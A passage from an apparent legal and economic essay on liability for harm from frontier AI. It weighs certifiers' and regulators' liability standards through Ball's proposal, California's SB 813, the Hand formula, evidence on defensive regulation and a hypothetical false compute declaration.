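Insurance helps victims only if they have a claim. Winau and colleagues, who studied the 2021 draft of the Act, conclude that *Schmitt* leaves such claims to national law. They add that courts cannot assume the Act protects individuals just because the medical rules do, and must examine the Act's own provisions. In their view, notified bodies need the threat of damages or fines because the companies they assess are also their customers. The draft allowed fines against notified bodies only for giving authorities false or incomplete information. The final Act also allows fines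 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover when notified bodies break their main duties, but that money does not go to victims.

### Should certifiers be strictly liable?

In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) compares AI certifiers with auditors and credit rating agencies, which investors rely on to check companies' claims. In theory, gatekeepers stay honest to protect their reputations: an auditor with hundreds of clients has more to lose from a scandal than it can earn by helping one of them cheat. This incentive fails if outsiders cannot tell when the gatekeeper has made a mistake, or if one client pays a large share of its fees. Both problems are likely with frontier AI, since outsiders see little of the testing and certifiers have only a few large developers to work for.

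Some legal scholars would make financial gatekeepers strictly liable, with a cap on damages. Langenbucher rejects this for AI certifiers. She would instead require certifiers to be accredited and independent and to publish their testing methods. She would also create a body inside each client, similar to an audit committee, to help technical and legal experts understand each other.

Strict liability would give certifiers a reason to be careful, but it might leave developers with nobody willing to certify them. An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, while the standards for testing frontier models are still changing. A small testing firm could do everything experts recommended and still go bankrupt because a model had a weakness nobody knew to look for. Negligence is a more realistic standard, provided the certifier has to look further when something seems wrong, as TÜV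 had to.

### Ball's shield for certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several competing private certifiers. Developers could choose one, which would audit them every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for a user's misuse of its model.

Ball's protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if an AI agent escaped from a test. Ball compares frontier AI with electricity and telephone networks, whose owners do not generally pay when customers use them to commit crimes. However, a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, whereas a power company cannot tell what a customer is doing with electricity. Ball also thinks that judges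 and juries with no expertise in AI would set inconsistent standards.

Critics expect certifiers to compete on leniency, because developers would choose the least demanding one. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its liability protection. Suppose companies A and B use the same lax certifier. If B's model causes a disaster, the commission could revoke the certifier's licence and A would lose its protection too, so A has a reason to choose a stricter certifier.

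This answer is only partly convincing. One developer may not know how the certifier treats another. The more developers a certifier has as clients, the more disruptive it would be to revoke its licence, and officials might hesitate if revocation exposed half the industry to lawsuits. Ball accepts that revocation is a blunt instrument and intends it for serious misconduct. A certifier that was only somewhat lenient could therefore keep its clients and its licence.

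Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as limiting the protection to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that, courts could presume that the developer took reasonable care, or offer it no protection.

### How California weakened the idea

California's SB 813 originally offered an even broader shield from liability. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have been a complete defense to claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there.

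In the analysis's example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. That might leave only the Attorney General, who had chosen the certifier. The bill's author agreed to replace the defense with a presumption of due care, and the final law dropped the presumption too.

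| Proposal or law | Effect on a claim against the developer | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's main proposal | Certification bars tort claims over misuse by users | No protection for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Certification is a complete defense to claims for injury or property damage | No protection for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, after the April 2025 hearing | The court presumes that a certified developer took due care | The claimant can introduce evidence to the contrary |
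| SB 813, as enacted | The fact that an audit took place is relevant evidence | The court can still find the developer liable |

Suppose intruders use a certified model to shut down a hospital, and the certifier never tested whether the model could attack hospital software. Under Ball's main proposal, the hospital would have to show at least gross negligence by the developer. Under California's law, the hospital would only have to prove ordinary negligence, and it could argue that an audit with such an obvious gap deserves little weight.

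The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected even to the weaker rule. It warned that companies would buy audits mainly to defend themselves in court, which would make the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. It also noted that the bill did not explain how the state would formally identify the standards that make an audit relevant. The second objection is stronger, because a developer needs to know before the audit which standards will count.

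### What should the state answer for?

If the state were liable for every bad certificate, certifiers would have less reason to be careful. But the state chose the certifier, and a victim may have no other way to tell whether it was competent. The regulator should at least be liable for failing to make simple checks, such as whether the certifier is insured or belongs to the developer it assesses. The text of SB 813 that CalMatters publishes does not require verification organisations to carry insurance, so California's agency would have to add that condition itself.

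Judging a certifier's technical skill is harder, and officials who investigate properly can still choose badly, so a duty of reasonable care is fairer here. As explained earlier, California's immunities would probably defeat many claims that officials breached this duty anyway.

The state has less excuse for failing to act once it has evidence against a certifier. California's verification organisations must report every year on their methods and on changes in funding that affect their independence. If one reported that a single developer now provided 80% of its income, and the agency did not follow this up for a year, the rule in *Schmitt* could apply to the agency too. The agency would not have to investigate every certifier constantly, but it would have to look further when it had signs of a problem.

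The state should accept more liability if it also takes away victims' other claims. Under the first version of SB 813, a family could have lost its claim against a negligent developer and then found the state immune from claims over its choice of certifier. If a legislature wants to shield developers, it should make sure someone else can pay, for example by requiring certifiers to carry enough insurance and using public money if the insurance runs out. European human rights law adds a further limit. In *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993), a case about corporal punishment in a private school, the Strasbourg court held that a state cannot escape responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies.

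A regulator will be more willing to withdraw a certifier's recognition if honest developers do not suffer for it. Under the AI Act, properly issued certificates can remain valid for nine months after a notified body loses its status. National authorities must confirm that the certified systems pose no risk, and another notified body must take responsibility for them and complete an assessment within 12 months. Officials can therefore remove a bad certifier without forcing all its clients off the market at once.

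## Should a regulator answer for its care or for the result?

A regulator might owe compensation because it was careless, or because harm occurred, whether or not it was careless. Choosing between these standards affects how officials behave as well as who pays after a disaster. Officials who expect to pay for every mistake may refuse models they should approve. Economists can explain why this might happen, but there is little good evidence on whether it does.

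### How much care is worth taking?

Suppose a regulator has to decide how thoroughly to review an AI model before approving its release. A disaster caused by the model would cost $10 billion. The table uses invented figures to compare three options. Expected harm is the cost of a disaster multiplied by its probability.

| Review | Cost of the review | Probability of disaster | Expected harm | Expected total |
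|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 0.6% | $60 million | $70 million |
| Extended | $40 million | 0.5% | $50 million | $90 million |

The basic review is best because it has the lowest total of review costs and expected harm. The extended review would make a disaster slightly less likely, but it would cost another $30 million and reduce expected harm by only $10 million.

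Learned Hand, an American judge, turned this comparison into a test for negligence in a 1947 case. De Mot and Faure, in *State Liability*, an economic analysis of claims against public bodies, write it as:

C < P × H

Omitting a precaution is careless if it costs less than the reduction in the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If the harm would be $10 billion, a basic review that costs $10 million and lowers its probability by 0.4 percentage points reduces the expected harm by $40 million, so skipping the review would be careless. Stopping there would not be careless, because an extended review would cost another $30 million and lower the probability by a further 0.1 percentage points, which reduces the expected harm by only $10 million.

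Under a negligence rule, a regulator that carries out the basic review spends $10 million and owes nothing if a disaster follows. If it skips the review, it faces expected damages of $100 million. Under strict liability, it pays for both the review and any harm, so its expected costs are the totals in the last column. The basic review is the cheapest choice under either rule, but the remaining $60 million of expected harm falls on victims under negligence and on the regulator under strict liability.

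### Why strict liability encourages refusals

That $60 million matters when the regulator decides whether to approve the model at all. Suppose the model passes the basic review, and its release would be worth $200 million to the developer and its customers. The regulator should approve it, since the benefits are much larger than the expected harm. But under strict liability, the regulator would face $60 million in expected damages if it approved the model and none if it refused, and it would receive no share of the $200 million. A regulator that wanted to protect its budget would therefore refuse.

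A private company has less reason than a public official to be overcautious because it pays for its own precautions. According to De Mot and Faure, officials often have to balance two costs that both fall on other people. A safety inspector who demands an unnecessary precaution makes the inspected company pay for it. Similarly, an AI regulator could order an extended review when a basic one would do, if most of the cost came from delays to the developer's product.

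Making the regulator also pay for wrongful refusals would only partly correct this. The developer could sue for its lost profits, but people who would each have gained a little from the model would not sue. Charging developers for approval might work better. A charge of $70 million per approval would cover the review and the expected damages, so the regulator would have no financial reason to refuse. The developer would apply only if it expected to earn more than that from the model. But the charge would be hard to set, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of disaster for a frontier model. If the true probability after a basic review were 1.2% instead of 0.6%, the charge would cover only half of the expected damages.

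A negligence standard can also make regulators overcautious if courts expect too much. Suppose the regulator thinks a judge would wrongly find it careless for stopping at the basic review. It would then face $70 million in costs with the basic review, including expected damages, but only $40 million with the extended one. It would therefore choose the extended review, although this costs society $20 million more overall. De Mot and Faure use a similar example to show that this effect is likely even if judges are too lenient as often as they are too strict, because one more precaution usually costs much less than losing a lawsuit.

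### When taxpayers pay the damages

These calculations assume that decision-makers care about the cost of damages. If the Treasury pays, an official who skips a review may lose nothing, so neither rule gives her a financial reason to be careful. Hans-Bernd Schäfer, whose work De Mot and Faure discuss, doubts that liability deters governments at all. Politicians want to be re-elected, and they may have left office years before a court awards damages.

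De Mot and Faure think Schäfer goes too far. Damages leave politicians with less money for things voters want, and career officials stay long enough to see their agency lose money and its reputation. But they acknowledge that no empirical evidence settles the question.

Taking damages out of the regulator's own budget would give officials a stronger incentive to avoid mistakes, but it could also make the next mistake more likely. A regulator with an annual budget of $50 million that had to pay one victim $20 million might need to dismiss many of its reviewers.

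Officials may be overcautious even if they are immune from damages, because they still face political pressure to refuse approval. The public is likely to notice if an approved model shuts down a hospital, but cannot identify the patients whom a rejected model would have helped.

### Are financial supervisors defensive?

When officials add unnecessary checks, delay decisions or refuse applications to avoid being sued, lawyers call this defensive regulation, or a "chilling effect". De Mot and Faure (2014), in *Public Authority Liability and the Chilling Effect*, report that some studies find this effect and others do not. They think researchers have lacked a theory of when to expect it.

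Financial supervisors are useful to study because their liability varies so much between countries. International standards for bank supervision call for legal protection for supervisors, but some European countries let people sue them for ordinary negligence.

In 2013 an online survey asked senior financial supervisors across the European Union how the threat of liability affected their work. It received 119 complete responses from 44 authorities in 27 countries. The 105 supervisors who thought their organisation could be liable answered the detailed questions. Most described the effect of liability as neutral or positive. Supervisors who knew of limits on their organisation's liability did not answer significantly differently from the rest. Answers also did not differ significantly between countries with immunity, gross negligence, ordinary negligence and no-fault rules.

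The survey is evidence against the idea that ordinary negligence liability paralyses supervisors. That evidence is somewhat stronger because supervisors had some reason to complain about lawsuits, since complaints might have won them more protection. But the survey measured opinions rather than decisions, and officials may not notice their own caution. At least half of the authorities supplied no more than two responses each, and a sample of 105 could easily miss a modest effect.

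Dutch supervisors gave similar answers to an earlier, smaller inquiry, when they were still liable for ordinary negligence. They reported no sign of defensive conduct, and none asked for a limit on liability. The Netherlands nevertheless limited their liability to gross negligence and bad faith in 2012.

Better evidence would come from comparing similar decisions by officials who faced different rules for reasons unrelated to their cases. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses a similar method to estimate the effects of strict supervision in a crisis. State bank examiners are more lenient than federal ones, and the researchers use the schedule on which examiners rotate to make the estimate. But a strict examiner does not necessarily fear a lawsuit, so the study does not measure the effect of liability.

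### New Zealand's building inspectors

New Zealand's building consent authorities, which are mostly local councils, approve building plans and inspect the work. They were often sued after the leaky building crisis of the 1990s and 2000s, which affected about 42,000 buildings. New Zealand uses joint and several liability, so an owner can recover the whole loss from any party that helped cause it. Builders had often gone bankrupt, leaving the council to pay.

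A court held the council 20% responsible for defects in Auckland's Nautilus apartment building. But the council paid about 95% of the NZ$24 million in compensation, according to the *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment.

These councils are a good test of whether fear of liability makes officials defensive. Consultants estimated that negligence cost them NZ$1.1 billion between 2008 and 2018, including NZ$332 million to cover the shares of absent parties. Yet the ministry reported in 2022 that it had found no "concrete evidence" of authorities taking too much care. According to MBIE's *Risk, liability and insurance in the building sector*, some authorities worried about being the last solvent defendant, while others said liability was not a main influence on their decisions. Some people in the industry thought the extra scrutiny was an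 improvement, because councils had previously been too lax.

The ministry also looked at how quickly authorities processed consents. They took an average of 14 working days in mid-2021, although about a quarter of them fell far short of meeting the 20-day legal limit. New Zealand ranked above Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States in a World Bank comparison of construction permits, despite its tougher liability rule. The comparison is weak evidence, because the countries differ in many other ways. Councils also had to meet new accreditation requirements after the crisis, so stricter checks would not prove that they feared lawsuits.

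In 2022 the ministry rejected both a cap on councils' liability and a gross negligence standard, because either would move losses onto homeowners. By 2025 it had changed its position and recommended proportionate liability, under which a council that is 20% responsible pays only 20% of the loss, even if the builder is bankrupt. Its 2025 statement describes councils as risk-averse, but the ministry could not find quantitative data to estimate the effects of reform and relied mainly on legal principles, consultation and Australia's experience. Official reviewers found that the analysis only partially met their quality standards.

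Politicians were more confident. RNZ (2025) reports that the building minister, Chris Penk, blamed "risk-averse" councils for frustrating delays. Campbell Barry, a mayor and vice president of the councils' national association, also expected councils to become less cautious once their liability fell. He may be right, but councils benefit from the reform whether or not it speeds up their work.

The government introduced the reform in a bill in June 2026. The reform would apply to building consents issued at least a year after the bill becomes law, according to MBIE's official statement, *Building Amendment Bill* (2026). In September the bill was still with a select committee, which was due to report by 29 December (New Zealand Parliament, 2026).

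Comparing consents from before and after the change would give better evidence than the consultations, but researchers would still struggle to isolate the effect of liability. The bill would also require home warranties for many residential projects worth at least NZ$100,000, and professional indemnity insurance for designers. If councils became faster, the warranties or other changes to the consent system might be the reason.

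### Mistakes in drug approval

Medicines regulators can err by approving a drug that does not work or by rejecting one that does. A common statistical threshold gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. A lower threshold lets fewer ineffective drugs through but rejects more effective ones if the trial stays the same size.

Montazerhodjat and Lo, in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, used data on the severity of different diseases to weigh the harm to American patients from approving an ineffective drug against the harm from rejecting an effective one. The usual standard allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of approval. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, they found that the best threshold is 27.9%, because a dying patient with no other treatment has little to lose from trying a drug that might not work. For less deadly conditions such as prostate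 cancer, the best threshold is below 2.5%, so the usual standard is too lenient. A similar calculation for a heart failure device gave 3.2%, close to the usual figure.

This research is often relevant to claims that regulators are too cautious, but it calculates what officials should do and does not test why they do otherwise. Fear of lawsuits does not obviously explain a standard that is too strict for one disease and too lenient for another. The research suggests that an AI regulator should vary its caution from model to model. A mistaken refusal could lead to deaths if the model would have helped doctors treat a disease, but would matter much less if the model only wrote advertisements.

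None of this research shows how much a change in liability would alter an AI regulator's decisions. Legislators designing a strict rule should take the risk of defensive regulation seriously, but they do not have enough evidence to justify complete immunity on that ground alone.

### The case for immunity

Immunity lets officials make difficult decisions without worrying about how a judge will view those decisions after a disaster. A regulator that approves a hundred useful models and one harmful one will face lawsuits only about the harmful one. Immunity also keeps attention on the developer, which made the model and profits from it. De Mot and Faure point out that a company may become less careful if it expects its regulator to catch its mistakes or pay part of the damages.

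However, blanket immunity also protects officials who delete a valid entry or skip a legally required test. Neither mistake involves a difficult choice. Voters are unlikely to punish such mistakes, since they may never hear about them or may care more about taxes and schools, but a lawsuit can at least reveal what happened.

Supporters of immunity can answer that auditors and legislators can investigate such mistakes, that courts can order an agency to correct them, and that the law can make an exception for bad faith. These measures are good reasons not to rely on damages alone, but none would compensate a hospital harmed by an agency's ordinary carelessness. Immunity is easiest to defend for broad policy choices, such as where to set the compute threshold.

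### The case for a duty of means

A duty of reasonable care requires only what the regulator could sensibly have done with the knowledge and staff it had. It leaves officials free to approve a worthwhile model that still carries some risk. It can also become more demanding as tests improve, without a new law each time.

The main objection to a care standard is that victims will rarely be able to prove carelessness. De Mot and Faure imagine an official who handles 1,000 applications a year and gets 995 right. Spending more time on each file might prevent the five mistakes, but it could cost more than the mistakes do. All five decisions may be unlawful even though the official took sensible care. Someone harmed by one of them cannot easily tell whether the official made a mistake despite taking care or never read the file.

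The written records suggested earlier would help, especially if courts presumed that an unrecorded check never took place. De Mot and Faure go further, suggesting that a court should generally treat an unlawful decision as careless when it cannot verify the official's effort. Otherwise the regulator could dismiss every mistake as bad luck.

The standard of care is harder to set for a new technology. If no regulator has reviewed a similar model, a judge has no ordinary practice to compare with the official's conduct, and would have to rely on expert evidence and on whether the official followed up obvious warnings. A gross negligence standard, like the Law Commission's serious fault test, would avoid some of these disputes, but victims of ordinary carelessness could not recover damages from the regulator.

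### The case for strict liability

Strict liability protects victims who had no say in approving a model. The public benefits from AI, so it seems fair for taxpayers to share the losses of the few people it injures. Victims also avoid a long argument about what a reasonable official would have done. The regulator knows its own work better than any judge, and strict liability gives it a reason to adopt cheap precautions that no court has thought to require.

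The greatest weakness of making a regulator answer for the result is that it encourages the regulator to refuse approvals. It can also discourage the regulator from looking for its own mistakes. De Mot and Faure discuss an argument about companies that must pay for their employees' wrongdoing. If nobody else is likely to discover the wrongdoing, a company that investigates it may only give victims the evidence they need to sue. An AI regulator that found an error in an old approval might have the same reason to keep quiet.

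A legislature could answer these objections by charging developers for approvals and making it an offence to conceal mistakes. But De Mot and Faure note that if the only aim is to compensate victims, insurance or a public fund may do so more cheaply than lawsuits. A fund like those for nuclear accidents would also avoid penalising officials for each approval. The regulator could still pay for its own recording errors without proof of fault, as the land registry does.

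### The case for different standards

The economic argument for protecting officials from liability is that they cannot be sure what a court will expect. That argument is much weaker when the law specifies exactly what they must do. An official who has to enter a complete filing within five days can comply without refusing anything, while one who has to judge whether a model is safe enough cannot be sure a court will agree.

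De Mot and Faure (2016), in *Discretion and the Economics of Defensive Behaviour by Public Bodies*, compared the law in England, France and Germany with this principle. They found that public bodies mainly have immunity where decisions are uncertain and often lack it where the law specifies the action. French and German law followed the principle more closely than English law did.

An AI scheme could therefore extend the split suggested earlier between keeping records and searching for hidden runs. Meeting deadlines and obtaining required test results could also be duties of result, while judging those results and responding to warnings would require only reasonable care. Leaks would need both rules, so the regulator might have to encrypt every file and also take reasonable care against other attacks.

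Critics can object that lawyers would argue over which standard applied. For example, if a developer files a false figure and the registry copies it accurately, the entry is wrong, but the regulator's real mistake was failing to detect the lie. The regulator might also avoid strict duties by keeping its rules vague. The economic case for strict duties towards developers is not settled either. *State Liability* (2012), which applies economic analysis to sample cases, suggests there may be an argument for limiting liability to gross negligence even when an official wrongfully cancels a licence.

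The legislature can manage the first two problems by writing specific tasks into the law and attaching a standard to each. Copying a figure and checking it would then be separate duties. Courts already have to draw similar lines under a single standard, as American judges do when they separate policy choices from fixed rules. A regulator deserves more protection from liability when it cancels a licence based on a safety judgment than when it does so because an official typed the wrong number.

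### A false declaration

Suppose a law requires developers to register any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for reinforcement learning. An independent laboratory must test each registered model for its ability to attack computer networks, and the developer must fix any serious weakness in the model's safeguards before release.

A developer declares that its model is exempt because the main training run used 9 × 10^25 operations. It leaves the box for later training blank, although reinforcement learning brought the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The registry checks one declaration in ten at random and accepts this one unchecked. Nobody tests the model. Four months later, intruders use it to shut down hospitals across the country, causing $10 billion in losses.

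The table shows how a court might decide the victims' claim against the regulator, leaving aside national rules on who is owed a duty.

| Standard | Did the regulator break its duty? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity, except for bad faith | The court does not need to decide | The victims lose |
| Gross negligence | Probably not, because it had a system of random checks | The victims probably lose |
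| Reasonable care | Probably, because asking about a blank box costs very little | The victims win if they prove causation |
| Duty of result: accept only complete declarations | Yes | The victims win if they prove causation |
| Strict liability for harm from any model that should have been registered | No breach is necessary | The victims win if they prove that the model caused the harm |
| Different standards for different tasks | Yes, because checking that a form is complete is a simple task | The victims win if they prove causation |

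The regulator would argue that random checks were a sensible use of limited staff. In the United States, that argument might be enough to defeat the claim, as it was in *Varig*. But the registry's website could have automatically rejected a form with a blank box, without any extra staff.

The outcome could have been different if the developer had typed "zero" in the box. The declaration would then have looked complete, and the regulator would have fulfilled its duty of result. The victims would have to argue that a reasonable office checks every declaration just below the threshold, for example by asking the cloud provider for its records. That argument is plausible if there are only a few such declarations each year, but much weaker if there are hundreds.

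The wording of the duty matters too. If the law required the registry to contain every model above the threshold, few regulators could carry out that duty. The regulator would be in breach even if a model was missing because its developer had forged its records perfectly, and it could hardly claim *force majeure*, since lying on official forms is foreseeable.

### Would a check have prevented the attack?

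The victims still have to connect the blank box to the attack, except under the strict rule. They must show what would have happened if an official had asked about it. Suppose the evidence supports these estimates, each assuming that the earlier steps went well:

- There is a 90% chance that the developer would have given the true figure.
- There is an 80% chance that the laboratory would have found the weakness.
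- There is an 80% chance that the developer would have fixed it properly.
- There is an 85% chance that the intruders could not have done the same damage with another model.

Every step is likely, but the chance of all four is only about 49%:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 ≈ 0.49

In an ordinary civil case, claimants usually have to show that their claims are more likely true than not. The victims could win if the judge applied this test to each of the four steps separately, but lose if the judge applied it to all four together. Judges rarely calculate probabilities like this, so much would depend on which witnesses they believed.

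Other tests of causation would help victims more. Under the approach in *Kotilainen*, victims would only need to show that a check had a real prospect of preventing or reducing the harm. A court that compensated people for a lost chance, as French courts sometimes do, might award 49% of the losses. The legislature could also make the regulator prove that a check would have made no difference. That would help victims most when nobody could establish what the laboratory would have found.

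If registration involved only filing a form, a correct entry would not have stopped the intruders, and the victims would lose under every standard except strict liability.

### Evidence that nobody wants to disclose

The victims may not be able to get the evidence they need. They need the developer's training records to prove that the training run exceeded the threshold, but the developer will call those records trade secrets. They need the registry's files and internal instructions to prove carelessness. Their experts may need to test the model to prove that the laboratory would have found the weakness, and the results could help other intruders.

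A court could let only named lawyers and experts see this material, or appoint its own expert. The expert could read the training records and report only whether the total exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations. Questions about the model's weaknesses are harder to answer with a yes or no, so part of the hearing might have to be private.

How much secret evidence the victims need also depends on the standard. Under the strict rule, they need the total number of operations and proof that the intruders used this model. Under a duty of result, they also need the declaration, which shows the blank box. Under a duty of reasonable care, they may also need to know how many declarations the office received, how it chose which ones to check and what its staff knew about the developer. If the regulator refused to produce those records, a court could draw an inference against it, as the European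 Court of Human Rights sometimes does.

### Losses larger than any budget

Even if the victims win, someone has to pay the $10 billion. Suppose the court finds the developer 90% responsible and the regulator 10%, but the developer can pay only $2 billion before it goes bankrupt and the regulator's annual budget is $50 million.

Under joint and several liability, the victims could claim the missing $8 billion from the regulator, which is 160 years of its budget. Under proportionate liability, the regulator would owe $1 billion, or 20 years of its budget. The victims would receive $3 billion altogether and bear the other $7 billion. If the law capped the regulator's liability at one year's budget, the victims would receive just over $2 billion.

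The regulator could not pay even its own share without help, so in practice either taxpayers or victims would bear the loss. Damages this large would also do little to improve officials' incentives, because an agency that cannot pay $1 billion has no more to lose from a judgment for $8 billion.

De Mot and Faure (2019) suggest in *Public Authority Liability and the Cost of Disasters* that public authorities may be much more willing to help after a disaster if the damage exceeds a certain level. The government might therefore compensate the hospitals even if the regulator had complete immunity. But the hospitals could not count on it, and someone injured in a smaller incident might get nothing. A compensation fund would let legislators decide in advance which victims to compensate.
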